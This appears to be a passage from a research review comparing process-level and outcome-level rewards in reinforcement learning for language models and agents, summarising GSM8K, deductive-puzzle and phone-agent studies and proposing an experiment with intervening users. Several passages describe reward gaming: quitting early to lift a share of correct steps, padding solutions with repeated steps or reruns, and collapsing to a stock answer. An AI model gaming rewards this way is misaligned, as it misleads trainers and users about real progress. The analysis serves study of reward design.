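Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents in the benchmark but a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks it often gave up early, before it could make many mistakes. This suggests that if a trainer rewarded the share of good steps, an agent could raise its score by giving up early. If the trainer rewarded the number of good steps instead, the agent could add unnecessary steps to raise its score.

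### Padded steps in mathematics

Padding is a worry in Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, which has one of the simplest comparisons of the two kinds of supervision. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The step signal came from the worked solutions in the dataset. A step earned a point if its result matched a calculation in the solution, and the process reward was:

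R_process = correct steps / total steps

The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. They also tried three mixtures. All the trained models used GRPO.

| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

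Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of the impressive ten-point gain is luck. The result for the 10% mixture is a reason for caution, because this small amount of process reward made the model worse than outcome rewards alone, while larger amounts made it better. They suggest that the two signals conflict, but scores may also vary by several points between training runs. The process reward may also include the outcome, since the last calculation in a worked solution normally gives the answer.

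The process-trained model's reasoning got worse by most of the paper's measures. On a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% before training. Its solutions differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-trained model. The paper's results table does not support its abstract, which reports the opposite on both points.

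Under this formula, a model can raise its reward by repeating correct steps. Suppose it writes four steps and gets three right, for a reward of 0.75. If it repeats two of the correct calculations and the program counts them again, the reward rises to 5/6, or 0.83, though the model has solved nothing more. Palandye and colleagues added a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference, but if the reference has four steps, this six-step solution avoids the penalty. An agent with a similar reward could pad its work by rereading files or rerunning passing tests. A user who approved every action would notice this quickly, but nobody would notice it during an unattended run.

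This experiment has no tools or user, and the model answers each test question in a single response. If the accuracy gain is real, it comes from denser feedback for a model too small to learn much from final answers.

### Outcome rewards that fail for another reason

Training on outcomes sometimes fails completely, but such a failure isn't always a good argument for step scores. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They gave three small Qwen models puzzles in which the prices of restaurant dishes depend on one another. To find the price a puzzle asked for, a model had to solve a chain of equations. In half of the puzzles one equation was missing, and the correct answer was "Unknown".

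All three models trained with GRPO learned to answer "Unknown" every time, so they got every unanswerable puzzle right and every answerable one wrong. Outcome rewards did little to correct this. If all the attempts at an answerable puzzle fail, they get the same score, so each attempt's score minus the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

Step scores might have helped by separating better failures from worse ones. But two other remedies also worked, at least for some of the models. One kept GRPO but started with 5-variable puzzles before moving on to the full 15 variables. The other, called ANCHOR, adds one correct worked solution to each group of attempts, so the failures can always be compared with something better.

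| Model | GRPO | Easier puzzles first | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 50.0% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 50.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60.6% |

ANCHOR isn't pure outcome supervision, because a worked solution contains every step, but it doesn't score the model's own steps. The easier puzzles added no information about steps, yet they helped the largest model far more than the worked solutions did. For agents, this suggests that a trainer whose model fails every long task should also try shorter tasks before collecting step labels. Neither remedy depends on whether people watch the model work.

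### Training with someone who steps in

Some training does include intervention. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing, mostly on real phones. Human annotators replay its failed attempts, find the decisive wrong step, and write down the correct action and the reason for it. A stronger teacher model also scores the agent during some attempts. If the scores stay low, for example because the agent keeps repeating an action, the teacher takes over and shows how to recover.

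Training then has three stages. The agent learns first by copying examples, next through reinforcement learning with rewards for single steps, and finally through reinforcement learning in continuous interaction with real or nearly real phones, where it practises long tasks and recovery. The finished model completes 72.0% of tasks on the developers' own benchmark, RealMobile, and 78.9% on the public benchmark AndroidWorld. These scores reflect the whole process, so we can't tell from them how much the takeovers or the step rewards contributed.

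A takeover looks like a user grabbing the phone, but as with the rewritten steps in *ToolComp*, the agent doesn't have to respond to an objection. The takeover shows the agent how to recover from its own mistakes. Records of closely supervised use lack such examples. If the takeovers help, they prepare the agent to recover when nobody is there to step in.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* is closer to real use because the model responds to simulated users. If a model trained this way did better with real people, the training's resemblance to real use would be a natural explanation, but that resemblance would come from including a user, not from scoring steps.

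Developers seem to want both multi-turn and long-horizon training environments, according to interviews by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. If "multi-turn" means more messages from a user, and not only more exchanges with software, this suggests that developers expect agents to work alone for longer and to keep dealing with people. The interviews don't show whether training on both works.

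### The experiment that would test the resemblance

To find out whether step-level supervision prepares a model for step-by-step use, researchers could train one copy of a model with step-level supervision and another with outcome supervision, then test each copy alone and with a person or simulated user who intervenes.

| | Tested alone | Tested with someone who steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with step scores | Measured (GiGPO, iStar and CSO) | Not measured in these experiments |
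| Trained on final results | Measured (GRPO, RLOO and ETO) | Not measured in these experiments |

SOTOPIA is closest to the right-hand column, but its conversation partner doesn't supervise the agent, and it has no version of the task that the agent does alone. *RealCLI* and *SWE-Touch* cover both kinds of test, but they use finished models whose training differs in much more than step scores.

Write S for the success rate of the copy trained with step scores and O for that of the other copy. The important quantity is how much the advantage of step scores grows when someone steps in:

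D = (S_user − O_user) − (S_alone − O_alone)

The left-hand column could come from the smaller model on ALFWorld, where GiGPO reached about 86% and GRPO about 73%, a difference of 13 points. The right-hand column is invented. If interruptions lower both copies' scores by 6 points, to 80% and 67%, the gap stays at 13 points and D is zero. Step scores are then worth having only for the same reason as before. If interruptions instead lower the step-trained copy's score by 2 points and the other's by 10, to 84% and 63%, the gap grows to 21 points and D is 8. In that case, step-level training has prepared the model for intervention in a way the tests alone couldn't reveal. If D were negative, step scores would have made the model relatively worse at working with people.

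The experiment would have to be large. At success rates near 80%, detecting a D of 5 points reliably takes roughly 2,000 attempts per cell, so the 103 questions of GAIA would be far too few. The researchers would also need several training runs of each kind, because GiGPO's overall success rates had a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points between runs. If one copy succeeds nearly 100% of the time alone, it has little room to improve with a user, which distorts D. Training both copies until they do equally well alone would avoid that problem.

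The test should also vary when the user steps in. In one version, the user would interrupt between single actions. In another, the user would reply only after the agent stops, perhaps with the work already half-finished, as in the benchmark for SWE-1. The step scores could vary in the same way, with one copy scored on each action and another on each turn. If scoring each action helped only when the user interrupted between actions, the resemblance between step-level supervision and real use would matter for people who still approve each command, but not for those who have switched on auto-approve.
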